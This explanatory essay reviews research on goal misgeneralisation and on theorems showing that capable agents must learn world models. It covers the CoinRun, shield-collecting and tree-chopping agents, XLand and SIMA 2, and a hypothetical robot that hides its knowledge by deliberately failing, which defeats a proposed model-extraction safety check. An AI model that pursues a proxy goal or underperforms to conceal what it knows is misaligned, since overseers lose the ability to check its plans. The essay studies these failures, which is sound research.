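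The follower is harder to classify. It easily meets the looser definition, assuming its pursuit of the bot would count as goal-directed under the calculation. To meet the stricter one, it would have to be able to find the right order with only an anti-expert present. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that it cannot solve the task when the bot is absent.

The agent had the information it needed. In the five-sphere example, the anti-expert's route runs through five of the ten possible pairs of spheres, and the penalties show that all five are wrong. The remaining five pairs, A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–A, form the right cycle. An agent that knew how to use the penalties could learn as much from this anti-expert as from an expert.

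This type of agent can learn the skill. In a small, empty world with four spheres, an agent of the same design first learned to follow the bot, then to remember its route, and finally to work out the order of the spheres alone by trial and error. It ended up more efficient than the bot. But it reached the last stage only by going through the earlier ones, and an agent trained without a bot learned to avoid the spheres altogether.

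The follower never got to the last stage, because of how its training was paced. Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much an agent gains from the bot:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the bot's score, and the three A terms are the agent's scores with the bot present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half only. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores E, 0 and half of E, which gives a CT of 0.75. One that also remembers perfectly has a CT of 1, and one that never needs the bot has a CT of 0. Training made the worlds harder when CT rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier account of the project, explains that the harder worlds stopped the agent from becoming independent of the bot.

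So it is unclear whether the follower could quickly learn to manage without a good guide. Shah and colleagues still count it as a case of goal misgeneralisation, which seems reasonable, since the harm comes from skilful copying whether or not the agent had a better option. But their extra requirement matters for the repair. The agent would have to learn when to stop copying and, if it doesn't already know how to discover an order, it would have to learn that too. Bhoopchand and colleagues hypothesise that training with a variety of partners, including clumsy ones and ones with different objectives, would teach the agent whom to copy and when to explore alone, but they did not test this.

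### Shields after the monsters are gone

The experimenters created the unfamiliar situation by replacing the expert, but in another of Shah and colleagues' examples, the agent brings one about itself by doing well.

The agent moves around a 2D grid, earning 1 point for each apple it collects and losing 1 point when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points by themselves. If the agent has a shield when a monster catches it, the agent loses no points, and the monster and the shield are both destroyed.

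Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, which were too short to include much time without monsters, so shields were valuable for almost the whole episode. In the test, episodes lasted 200 steps. The agents rightly collected shields early on, and eventually all the monsters were destroyed. The agents then kept collecting large numbers of shields, even though shields were now worthless and fetching them took time that could have been spent on apples. Other agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include time after the monsters were gone. In the same test, these agents switched almost entirely to apples once the monsters were destroyed.

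The experimenters changed only the length of the episode. The agent itself got rid of the monsters by using its shields. A weak agent that never learned to pick up shields would have kept meeting monsters, as it had in training, so testing it would not have revealed a fault that appears only once the monsters are gone.

This case fits the stricter definition more clearly than the follower does, because the agents were already collecting apples, and going to an apple takes the same skill as going to a shield.

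In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the researchers recall that they knew from the start which mistake they wanted this experiment to produce. In early versions the agents ran away from the monsters, so the researchers made the monsters faster. In others the agents seemed to wander at random. The experiment shows that the mechanism works and that longer episodes can correct it, but it gives little evidence of how often the mechanism would arise by chance. The follower is better evidence on that point because no one had to engineer its failure.

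If an agent keeps learning, no situation stays unfamiliar for long, but continued training can correct a bad goal only if the agent has not already destroyed what it needs in order to improve. Shah and colleagues continuously trained an agent that earned rewards for chopping down trees. The best policy was to chop sustainably, but the agent learned to chop as fast as possible and wiped out the trees. In their version, the trees eventually grew back and the agent recovered. If the rules were changed slightly so that the trees could not grow back once wiped out, the agent could never recover.

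### How quick is quick?

Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, and they set no limit on how much tuning counts as quick. A network can learn many new things with enough training, so a generous limit would classify many capability failures as goal failures.

The definition might even reclassify the agent with the upside-down view. Brief training with flipped observations would plausibly restore its skills, since the spheres, the obstacles and the scoring are all unchanged. If it did, the agent would count as capable of the intended goal. Its behaviour also achieves another goal, "stay in this spot", so its capability failure would technically count as goal misgeneralisation. Commenters raised this difficulty about *2-D Robustness*, and the definition does not specify which goals count as real.

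Later work on language models defines capability differently. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the network's internal activity) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. This is stricter, because success after brief retraining is no longer evidence that the model already had the skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the probability that a model solves a task within a fixed computing budget. Above one threshold, the model can reliably do the task, and below another, close to zero, success is practically impossible. This is more precise than "quickly", although someone still has to choose the budget and the thresholds.

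*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) checks separately for lost skill in language models that behave worse after further training. It flags a model whose score on ordinary capability tests has fallen more than 5 percentage points below its original score. A model that repeats a user's mistake, for instance, may do so because it has become worse at recalling the right answer. The check is sensible and easy to run, but it would not have settled the case of the follower, whose general skills were intact and whose one doubtful skill was finding an order without help.

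The definition also assumes that the feedback in training was correct, which can be hard to establish. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it would give advice on robbing a grocery store. The people rating its answers had been told to put helpfulness first, so they might have rated such advice highly, in which case the feedback was wrong. When Shah and colleagues asked the InstructGPT researchers, they guessed that some raters would have scored the advice high and others low. The post suggests asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the goal misgeneralised, but it isn't possible to tell from the model's behaviour what the raters would have preferred.

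*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of studies of general-purpose systems, rates goal misgeneralisation as "poorly defined" and finds only one weak piece of evidence for it. The reviewers thought the behaviour in that study might be merely random or inconsistent. Shah and colleagues had faced the same question with a language model used to summarise news. They expected that the model might learn to state real-world facts, and would then invent some when summarising essays that contained none. It did sometimes invent facts, but they left the experiment out of their paper because their overall impression was that "it does weird stuff" and they could not see it competently pursuing a goal.

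## Agents given new goals in new worlds

The CoinRun agent and the follower were not goal-conditioned, so nobody could tell the first to fetch something else or the second to ignore its guide. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes goal-conditioned agents from DeepMind. They trained in XLand, a huge family of simulated games in which the goals, the terrain and the other players all vary.

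### Goals built from 212 predicates

An XLand task puts up to three players in a 3D world of floors, ramps and loose objects for 900 steps, or two minutes. Goals consist of predicates, statements that are true or false at a given moment. Four relations (near, on, seeing and holding) connect the players, five colours of floor and nine objects, which are cubes, spheres and pyramids in black, purple or yellow. This gives 212 predicates, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" and "the black cube is on the orange floor".

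A program joins up to three predicates, or their negations, into an option, and up to three options into a goal. The agent has to make every predicate in at least one option true. If a predicate φ counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, the reward for goal g in state s is

r_g(s) = max over options i of [min over predicates j in option i of φ_ij(s)]

Suppose the goal is "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow sphere, or see the opponent". An agent that holds the purple sphere far from the yellow one, with no opponent in view, meets only one of the two conditions in the first option and doesn't meet the second option, so its reward is 0. If the opponent walks into view, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step until the opponent leaves its view.

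About 200 predicates can form more than 10¹⁸ different goals of this size. A game consists of one goal for each player. The agent receives its own goal as a table of numbers, along with a first-person image of the world. It doesn't see the other players' goals or its own rewards, so it has to recognise from the image whether it has succeeded.

Random combinations of predicates almost never make a fully competitive game, so the program edits the goals piece by piece until the game is about as competitive and as balanced as the researchers want. Another program builds the worlds by fitting tiles together. To get harder terrain, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow pyramid while mutating the worlds, and they kept worlds where it succeeded sometimes but not too often. The main training also dropped tasks that were too easy or too hard for the agent at that stage. By the end of training,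 each agent of the final generation had played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, according to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021).

### Scores on unseen games

The test set had 1,678 pairings of a game with a world. The agent played each pairing with seven different co-players, including one that stood still and one that moved at random, which made 11,746 tasks. The training program discarded any world in the test set and any game that matched a test game, even if it matched only after swapping the objects' colours.

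Raw returns are hard to compare across these tasks. A player who starts beside the right sphere can collect nearly 900 points by standing still, while 100 might be a good score for a player who has to find an object and defend it. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided the agent's score for each goal by the best score that any mixture of previously trained agents could guarantee against the other players. If the best mixture gets 200 points and the new agent gets 150, its normalised score is 75%. They then ranked the normalised scores from worst to best and reported percentiles up to the median, so that very high scores on some goals could not hide failure on others.

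The final agent had a normalised score of 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. Scores are normalised against the performance of other agents, not perfect play, so they can exceed 100% and do not measure regret. The agent earned at least one point in 95% of the test tasks. The rest were impossible even for a human. Most of these required making an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one a physics bug had put the target out of reach.

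The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent averaged 585 points on these, which is at least 65% of the best possible score because no one can earn more than 900. It earned some reward in 36 of the 42.

The six failures are more informative than the average. In two of them, the other player followed the agent, and the agent had to lead it to a floor of a certain colour but never worked out that it could. In another, the target lay beyond a chasm, and the agent had to build a bridge from loose objects. It fell into the chasm and could not get out. No training world had contained a place the agent could not get out of, so it had never had a reason to avoid one.

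These look like capability failures, and one was easy to repair. After 100 million more training steps on the easier leading task, which took about half an hour, the agent consistently led the other player to the right floor. Those steps were 0.05% of the 200 billion it had already trained for. Shah and colleagues' definition would probably count the original agent as capable of leading, since a new agent trained for 100 million steps earned no reward on most of the hand-written tasks. But nothing suggests that the original agent was pursuing some other goal.

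In a world that the training program never generated, with no ramp to the upper floor, the agent threw objects about until a slab came to rest against the ledge. It then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. DeepMind cautioned that this kind of behaviour often looks accidental, even though it happens consistently.

### Changing the goal halfway through

In training, the goal never changed during an episode. Stooke and colleagues tested what would happen if it did, using 500 tasks from the test set in which the goal was a single predicate and the other players stood still. The agent pursued one goal for 450 unscored steps, then a different goal for another 900 steps, the length of a normal episode. For comparison, the researchers ran the same tasks but wiped the agent's memory when the goal changed. The normalised scores with and without the memory wipe were almost exactly the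 same.

The agent therefore did not keep pursuing the old goal to any noticeable extent. This is encouraging, but the result is weaker than it sounds, for three reasons. First, the agent's network stores its memory of what it has seen separately from the goal, which enters only at a later stage. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this design may be why the agent adapts so easily, and it also means there were few places in the network where the old goal could persist. Second, the goals were very simple. They were drawn from only 212 predicates and their negations, so the agent had very probably trained on nearly all of them, and only the switch was new. Third, the agent that kept its memory had already had 450 steps to look around. If what it learned was useful, it should have scored higher than the agent with no memory. Either that knowledge helped little in these tasks, or switching goals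 lowered the score slightly and cancelled out the benefit.

### Instructions in ordinary language

XLand's goals are formulas, but newer agents take instructions in words. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) turned a small version of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, into an agent that plays video games. The agent sees the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse. It learned mostly from recordings of people playing, labelled with instructions, and then from reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program could check. Without this training, the small Gemini model succeeded at 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the ten training environments, and a larger Gemini model succeeded at 7.0%.

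SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that SIMA 2 completed 65% of its tasks, compared with 31% for its predecessor, SIMA 1, and 71% for people. According to a chart caption in Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), these figures are for games that SIMA 2 had trained on. The people also had experience of the games.

SIMA 2 succeeds much less often in unfamiliar games. The SIMA Team tested it in ASKA, a Viking survival game, and in MineDojo, a set of tasks in Minecraft. It beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each. In MineDojo, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. Each category had 15 starting configurations, so 26 of 50 is not a 52% success rate. In ASKA, SIMA 2 completed less than a quarter of one fixed set of tasks.

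These tests were hard for people too. Players who knew video games but had never played either game succeeded at about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of MineDojo tasks. The SIMA Team concluded that the agent was approaching human performance on a first attempt, but warned against a direct comparison because people tended to fail because they ran out of time, and the agent because it explored badly.

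Minecraft was also only partly new. SIMA 2 had not been trained to play it, but Gemini had learned about its objects and terminology from the internet. ASKA is a cleaner test because it first became available in June 2024. The team also tried the agent in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model, where it could navigate to places it was told to go. They gave examples but no success rate.

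For some SIMA 2 tasks, the evidence of success has to stay on the screen for several seconds, and for others the agent may take only a limited number of actions after finishing. These rules make an agent less likely to get credit for passing through the goal on its way to somewhere else. Similar rules would have helped in CoinRun, where the agent collected many coins by accident.

SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without human demonstrations. A Gemini model scores the agent's attempts from video, and the agent trains on the scored attempts. After several rounds on a fixed set of ASKA tasks provided by people, the agent passed the success threshold on every task. In another ASKA experiment, a second Gemini model chose the tasks, and the agent learned enough to build a shelter within an hour. Because the agent trained in ASKA, these results show that it can learn there but don't show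 that it generalises better. In another experiment, the agent practised in Genie 3's urban scenes and then improved on most of the test tasks in natural scenes, which is evidence of better generalisation.

More recent work aims at longer tasks. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described research in EVE Online, a multiplayer game in which agents may have to plan over weeks, months or even years. SIMA 2 is far from being able to plan over such periods, since it has a short memory and struggles with long tasks.

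### Familiar parts in new combinations

Every new goal in XLand is a new arrangement of predicates the agent met in training. An agent cannot receive the goal "stand behind the cube", because "behind" is not one of XLand's four relations. Doing well on these new arrangements is still an achievement, because the agent had trained on a tiny fraction of the possible games and could not have done well on the others by memorising what to do for each goal.

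Some of the novelty, however, lay outside the agent's own goal. Hide and seek never appeared in training, but Stooke and colleagues note that agents had trained on the seeker's goal, "see the opponent", with opponents who had other goals. Only the opponent's goal was new, and the seeker never sees that goal, only the unfamiliar behaviour it produces. For the seeker, hide and seek is an old goal in a new environment, so success at it is environment generalisation.

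SIMA 2 has many more concepts and skills to combine. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it identified the red one. It also followed instructions in French and in emojis, although all its gameplay instructions in training had been in English. Its knowledge of tomatoes and French came from Gemini, and the new skill was connecting that knowledge to movement in a game.

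The main experiments on XLand and SIMA 2 don't show how much of the difficulty comes from new goals and how much from new worlds. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the environment and the task as separate variables, but defines a generalist agent's objective as its expected reward averaged over both, so one cannot tell from a high average which of the two an agent handles well. On XLand, Stooke and colleagues ran ablations, which remove one component at a time, but they removed parts of the training method and the network. Their test tasks always combined an unseen game with an unseen world. The SIMA Team compared familiar games with unfamiliar ones, but the tasks changed along with the games.

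The grid-world comparison by Nikulski and colleagues is the closest to the missing experiment. In it, training on only one kind of novelty lowered performance by a few percentage points. XLand would be a good place to repeat the comparison on a larger scale. Because its games and worlds are separate components, an experimenter could test agents on unseen games in training worlds and on training games in unseen worlds, then compare the scores.

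### When instruction and habit disagree

These agents clearly know a lot, and Richens and colleagues' proof suggests that this must include a world model if they are capable enough. It is less clear what they would pursue if a supplied goal conflicted with a habit from training, because the tests did not set up such a conflict. Changing the goal mid-episode came close, but the agent had no long history of pursuing the first goal over the second.

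As it plays, SIMA 2 outputs text describing its plans, such as going to look at a possible campfire. This text is only weak evidence about its goals, because SIMA 2 was trained to produce plausible explanations. It learned to do so from recordings of successful play to which Gemini had added suitable reasoning.

Training on many goals gets rid of some proxies. An XLand agent that always ran to the orange floor would fail at most of its goals and soon lose the habit. But a habit that brings reward under nearly every goal can survive. In one experiment, the agent could choose between two equally distant spheres, one of which the other player needed. As training went on, the agent increasingly left that sphere alone, even though doing so did not reliably earn it more reward. The goal allowed either sphere, so the preference came from something else in its training.

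The agent habitually tagged any player holding an object relevant to its goal, whatever that player was trying to do. Tagging removes a player from the world for three seconds and sends them back to where they started. The agent might even tag a player who was bringing it the sphere it had been told to fetch. It could then pick up the sphere and get full credit for following the instruction, because the score depends only on whether the supplied goal is true.

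## What new goals and new environments each require an agent to know

The XLand and SIMA 2 tests combined new goals with new environments. Two theorems from Google DeepMind treat them separately for idealised agents. One covers an agent that can carry out many goals in a single environment, and the other covers an agent with a single objective whose environment changes. In both cases, an agent that is competent enough must have learned certain facts about its environment, but the agent whose environment changes must have learned more.

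Here, "learned" means only that someone who watched how the agent responds to enough goals, or enough changes, could work out the facts from its choices alone. The proofs do not show whether the agent uses these facts to plan or how its network stores them.

### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent must end up with a predictive model if it is good at enough multi-step goals, even if its designers gave it no component for predicting the results of actions. This theorem about goals bears on an older dispute. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could come from reacting directly to the world, with no internal model, because the world is its own best model. Many later agents seemed to support him, since they coped with a wide range of tasks without a built-in component for prediction.

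The proof assumes a simple environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent sees the whole state and the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out traps like the chasm that the XLand agent fell into.

Goals consist of conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can require several conditions in order, and it can allow alternative sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, which is 3 here. The theorem applies to an agent that succeeds at every goal up to depth n at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

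To see how the proof works, suppose a robot works in a building with a stiff door. Each push opens the door with probability P, and the door then swings shut. The robot's designers want to find P without touching the door, by giving the robot goals and watching it. They give it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can raise its left arm, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times, or it can raise its right arm, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so its best choice is the likelier alternative, and the arm it raises shows which one it chose.

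If P is 0.7, the chance that the door opens at most six times is 0.35, so for k = 6 a perfect robot raises its right arm. The chance that it opens at most seven times is 0.62, so for k = 7 the robot raises its left arm. The designers try each value of k from 0 upwards, see the robot switch arms at 7, and estimate that P is 7/10.

A less competent robot gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.5, it may pick any alternative that is at least half as likely as the better one. For k = 6 the chances are 0.35 and 0.65, so it may pick either alternative, as it may for k = 7. For k = 5 and k = 8 the worse alternative is too unlikely. The robot must therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, which puts the estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

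Richens and colleagues derived a general bound from this idea. If P̂ is the estimate of P, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each push adds two sub-goals, pushing the door and getting the required result. Raising an arm adds one more to the total, so a goal with 25 pushes has a depth of 51. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error at that depth is about 0.105. Quadrupling the pushes to 100 raises the depth to 201 and halves the bound to about 0.053.

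Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it does at least that well up to depth 451, its choices still reveal P to within 0.105.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the possible error at depth 51 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.021, twice P. There is a 78% chance that 25 pushes will all fail to open the door, so even a perfect robot bets on "at most 0", and the designers estimate that P is zero. An agent could likewise meet the theorem's standard of competence without having learned that a rare accident was possible.

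An agent whose goals all concern the next step needs no model. To open the door now, the robot has to know which action is most likely to open it, but not how likely. If pushing and pulling work equally often, either choice is perfect, whether they work 1% of the time or 99%. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about any particular transition probability.

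The proof uses unusual goals, such as having a door open at most seven times in ten. People seldom give robots goals like this, and an agent could be good at ordinary errands without being good at them. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs only a small set of such goals, one for each value of k. They think many other sets would also work, but they have not yet shown that a set of everyday instructions would. XLand's goals, for instance, describe conditions at a single moment and have no ordered steps, so the theorem does not directly apply to the agents trained there.

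### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on recordings of random actions, ten agents for each length of recording. They asked each agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures at particular transitions. This method is simpler than the one in the proof. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

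| Depth of goals | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Both deeper goals and more training reduced the error. Going beyond depth 50 helped very little, probably because most of the remaining error came from the agent's own estimates of the transition probabilities. An agent that has seen only 500 random steps estimates them poorly, and asking it more questions cannot correct that.

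Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The method still recovered fairly accurate models from agents whose average failure rate was low. This is encouraging, since real agents are also likely to be good at many goals and very bad at a few.

The experiment does not test the claim against Brooks, however, because each agent explicitly learned a model from its recordings and planned with it. It is a fair test of the recovery method, which had access only to the agents' choices. For agents built without an explicit model, only the proof supports the claim.

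### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

The proof also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, whereas many trained agents choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise shows why this limit is needed. It succeeds half the time whatever P is. The best possible chance of success can't exceed 1, so the robot always does at least half as well as possible, but its choices reveal nothing about the door.

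The guarantee is weaker for agents that randomise. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 pushes, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.19 for these agents, compared with 0.105 for agents that don't randomise. He also showed that much simpler goals, each with only two alternative sequences, are enough for agents that don't randomise.

His extension to agents that see only part of the environment holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Suppose the robot is blindfolded and wanders at random, and its goal counts the first ten times it pushes the door. It will eventually push the door ten times, so it is as likely to succeed as a robot that can see. The only decision that takes skill is which arm to raise at the start, and to make it well the robot has to know how often the door opens.

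Cifuentes acknowledges that this result depends on how the goals are phrased. The robot's goal concerns the real door rather than anything it can observe, so it can succeed without ever finding out. If goals concerned only what the agent observes, a perfect agent would not need to know the underlying world. The result might also fail if slow success counted for less, since wandering at random would no longer be a good strategy. It is therefore still unclear how much of the world a camera-guided robot with a deadline must have learned.

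### Seeing a lamp on and forcing it on

The theorem about new environments concerns causes, which can differ even when all the ordinary statistics are the same. Suppose a factory has two lamps, X and Y. Each is on half the time, and they are in the same state 90% of the time. So both are on 45% of the time, both are off 45% of the time, and each of the two mismatches occurs 5% of the time. One lamp drives the other through an unreliable wire, but nobody can tell from these percentages which lamp drives which.

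A technician could find out which lamp drives the other by forcing lamp X on. If X drives Y, Y will then be on with probability 0.9. If Y drives X, forcing X on has no effect on Y, which will still be on with probability 0.5.

| | X drives Y | Y drives X |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Y is on | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that Y is on when X happens to be on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that Y is on when someone forces X on | 0.9 | 0.5 |
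| Chance that X is on when someone forces Y on | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A causal model contains enough information to fill in all four rows. It consists of a graph, with arrows from causes to their direct effects, and a probability for each value of each variable given its direct causes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any combination of values. For example, if X causes Y, the probability that both are on is P(X on) × P(Y on given X on) = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If Y causes X, it is P(Y on) × P(X on given Y on), which is also 0.45.

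An intervention is a change made from outside, such as the technician forcing a lamp on. Researchers write this intervention as do(X = on). We can predict its effects by deleting the factor for X from the product and keeping the other factors unchanged, because X no longer depends on its usual causes. The remaining factor is P(Y on given X on), which is 0.9, if X drives Y, and P(Y on), which is 0.5, if Y drives X.

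An intervention can fix a variable at one value, swap a variable's on and off values, or move an object by a fixed distance. Moving the coin in CoinRun is an intervention on the coin's position.

### One objective in many environments

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent whose decisions have low regret under a large enough set of such interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The set includes every intervention that changes a variable's value without reference to the other variables, and every random mixture of such interventions. The model covers all the variables that directly or indirectly affect the agent's utility, the quantity it is supposed to maximise.

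For a perfect agent, the model is exact. When regret is small, the possible error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after any of these changes.

One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and causes side effects, so symptoms no longer mean what they did on the old ward. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to relearn the job. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

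The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. To keep utility high whatever changes, an agent must know how utility depends on its direct causes. Those causes have causes of their own, which can disturb them, so the agent must know about these too, and the same argument applies all the way up the causal graph.

The proof again finds the point where the agent switches its choice. Suppose there are two lamps, X and Y. The agent can't see either lamp, and gets 1 point for correctly guessing whether Y is on. The experimenter announces that a technician will force X on with probability q, and will otherwise force Y off. The experimenter then raises q from 0 to 1.

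If X drives Y, the chance that Y is on is 0.9q. A perfect agent guesses "off" until this reaches one half, at q = 5/9, and then switches to "on". The experimenter can calculate from the switching point alone that forcing X on turns Y on with probability 0.5 ÷ (5/9) = 0.9. If Y drives X, the chance that Y is on is only 0.5q, so the agent has no reason to switch at any q below 1. The experimenter can therefore infer both the direction of the arrow and the strength of the link from the agent's guesses.

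The theorem assumes that the experimenter knows the agent's utility, since otherwise a change of guess could have many explanations. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, because an agent that can always give the same answer doesn't need to learn anything. There are finely tuned exceptions, such as a variable that affects how widely the results vary but not their average. Such a variable never affects the best decision, so the agent can ignore it.

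Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent knows what has changed. This makes their result stronger, because an agent that has to infer a hidden change needs at least as much knowledge.

The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decisions do not affect the environment. This holds for tasks like guessing whether a lamp is on or labelling an image, but fails for a robot that moves things around and for almost all agents trained by reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs, and expected the theorem to hold without it.

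In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version for agents whose actions do affect the environment, and showed how to apply it to agents that act over many steps and see only part of the state. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives the example of an agent that controls a sprinkler and knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. The agent earns utility when the grass is wet but loses some for using the sprinkler, so its best choice depends on how likely rain is to wet the grass.

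For this extension, Ceriscioli and Mohan assume in the workshop paper that the experimenter already knows which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities. In the sprinkler example, the experimenter would have to know how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass, and could then recover how the month affects the rain. They also assume that the agent's policy is perfect after every change, and say that they are working on the case of imperfect agents. Richens and Everitt's theorem allows for some regret but does not cover actions that affect the environment.

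### Why new environments demand more knowledge

Richens and colleagues combined their own theorem with the earlier one and concluded that environment generalisation requires strictly more knowledge than task generalisation. An agent that can handle every change to its environment must have learned a causal model, from which one can work out a good policy for any objective defined on the same variables. Such an agent therefore knows enough to handle every goal in that environment. However, an agent can handle every goal in one environment without knowing enough to handle every change to it.

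The two lamps illustrate the second step. Suppose a robot moves around the factory but can't touch the lamps, which come on or go off at random at every time step with the percentages given above. Its goal might be to reach the exit and wait until both lamps are on, or to visit the workbench when only X is on. The robot can find the best policy for any such goal from the transition function, which contains the 45% and 5% figures but not the direction of the wire. Two robots with opposite beliefs about that direction could therefore both perform perfectly on every goal.

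Now the technician forces X on with probability 0.8 and otherwise forces Y off, and the robot has to guess whether Y is on. If X drives Y, then Y is on 72% of the time and the robot should guess "on". If Y drives X, then Y is on only 40% of the time and the robot should guess "off". Always guessing "on" has no regret in the first case but a regret of 0.2 in the second. Always guessing "off" has a regret of 0.44 in the first case and none in the second. No policy is best in both cases, so the robot needs to know the direction of the wire to choose the best one.

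The example works only because the robot cannot touch the lamps. If one of its actions switched X on, the transition function would include that action's effect on Y, and a robot competent at enough goals would have to know that effect. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the transition function contains some causal information and leave open how much an agent with many goals must learn. The gap between the two kinds of knowledge should be smaller for agents that can manipulate more of their surroundings.

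The comparison is also between two extremes, competence at every goal and competence after every change, so a particular new environment need not demand more knowledge than a particular new goal. An agent may only have to keep walking to follow the coin into a longer corridor, whereas a new goal with 50 ordered steps could require precise knowledge of many transitions. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to have learned a less complete causal model.

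In grid-world experiments by Nikulski and colleagues, training with only the dynamics varying worked somewhat better than training with only the rewards varying. This fits the idea that new environments require more knowledge than new goals, but it is weak support because the theorems concern what a competent agent must know, not which training produces competence most efficiently.

### Competent at whose goal?

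Both theorems measure an agent's competence by its success at a goal the researcher has specified. They do not cover which goal the agent adopts.

Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning finds a policy from an environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find the goal from the environment and the policy. Their method finds the environment's transition probabilities from the goal and the policy, so the goal must already be known.

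The robot at the stiff door shows what happens when that input is wrong. Suppose the robot knows that P is 0.7 but is trying to fail. When k = 0, it raises its left arm, choosing the almost hopeless alternative in which the door never opens. The designers' method stops at this first left-arm choice and estimates that P is zero. This does not contradict the theorem, because the robot's failure rate is close to 1. But the designers might conclude that the robot knows nothing about the door, when it actually knows P and has a different goal.

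This limits one of the uses that Richens and colleagues propose, which is to extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether the agents' plans are safe, especially in areas that people do not understand well. The models would become more accurate as the agents became more capable. That would be valuable, but the guarantee applies only to agents that competently pursue the goals they are given. Richens and colleagues also describe a version that recovers what the agent believes rather than what is true. It assumes that the agent does well at the goals it is given by the standards of its own beliefs, so it would fail for the contrary robot too.

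The CoinRun agent falls outside the guarantee for the same reason. Its regret was high when the coin moved, so Richens and Everitt's theorem implies nothing about what it had learned. It may not have learned that the coin mattered, or it may have detected the coin and run past it, as the maze agent sometimes detected the cheese and went to the corner. A complete causal model of the game would not have determined whether the agent pursued the coin or the end of the level, because the same model contains enough information to find a good policy for either.

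## New goals and hidden environment changes together

Richens and colleagues' theorem about many goals keeps the environment fixed, and the companion theorem about changing environments assumes that the agent knows what has changed. But a working robot could be given a new destination on the day a worn wheel starts pulling it to the left, with no warning about the wheel. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of case.

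In their setting, an environment comes in several versions, which they call domains. The domains share states, actions and goals, but an action may have different results in each. The domain stays fixed throughout an episode. The agent sees its goal and the current state but not the domain, so it has to infer the domain from the results of its earlier actions in the episode. It chooses each action from its goal and its memory, which can be any summary of the episode so far.

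The test environment, ForkWorld, is a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with one arm up and one arm down. The goal names the arm whose end the agent must reach. In the normal domain, the "up" action moves the agent up and "down" moves it down. In the swapped domain, they do the opposite. An agent with the goal "up" must therefore choose "up" at the fork in the normal domain and "down" in the swapped one.

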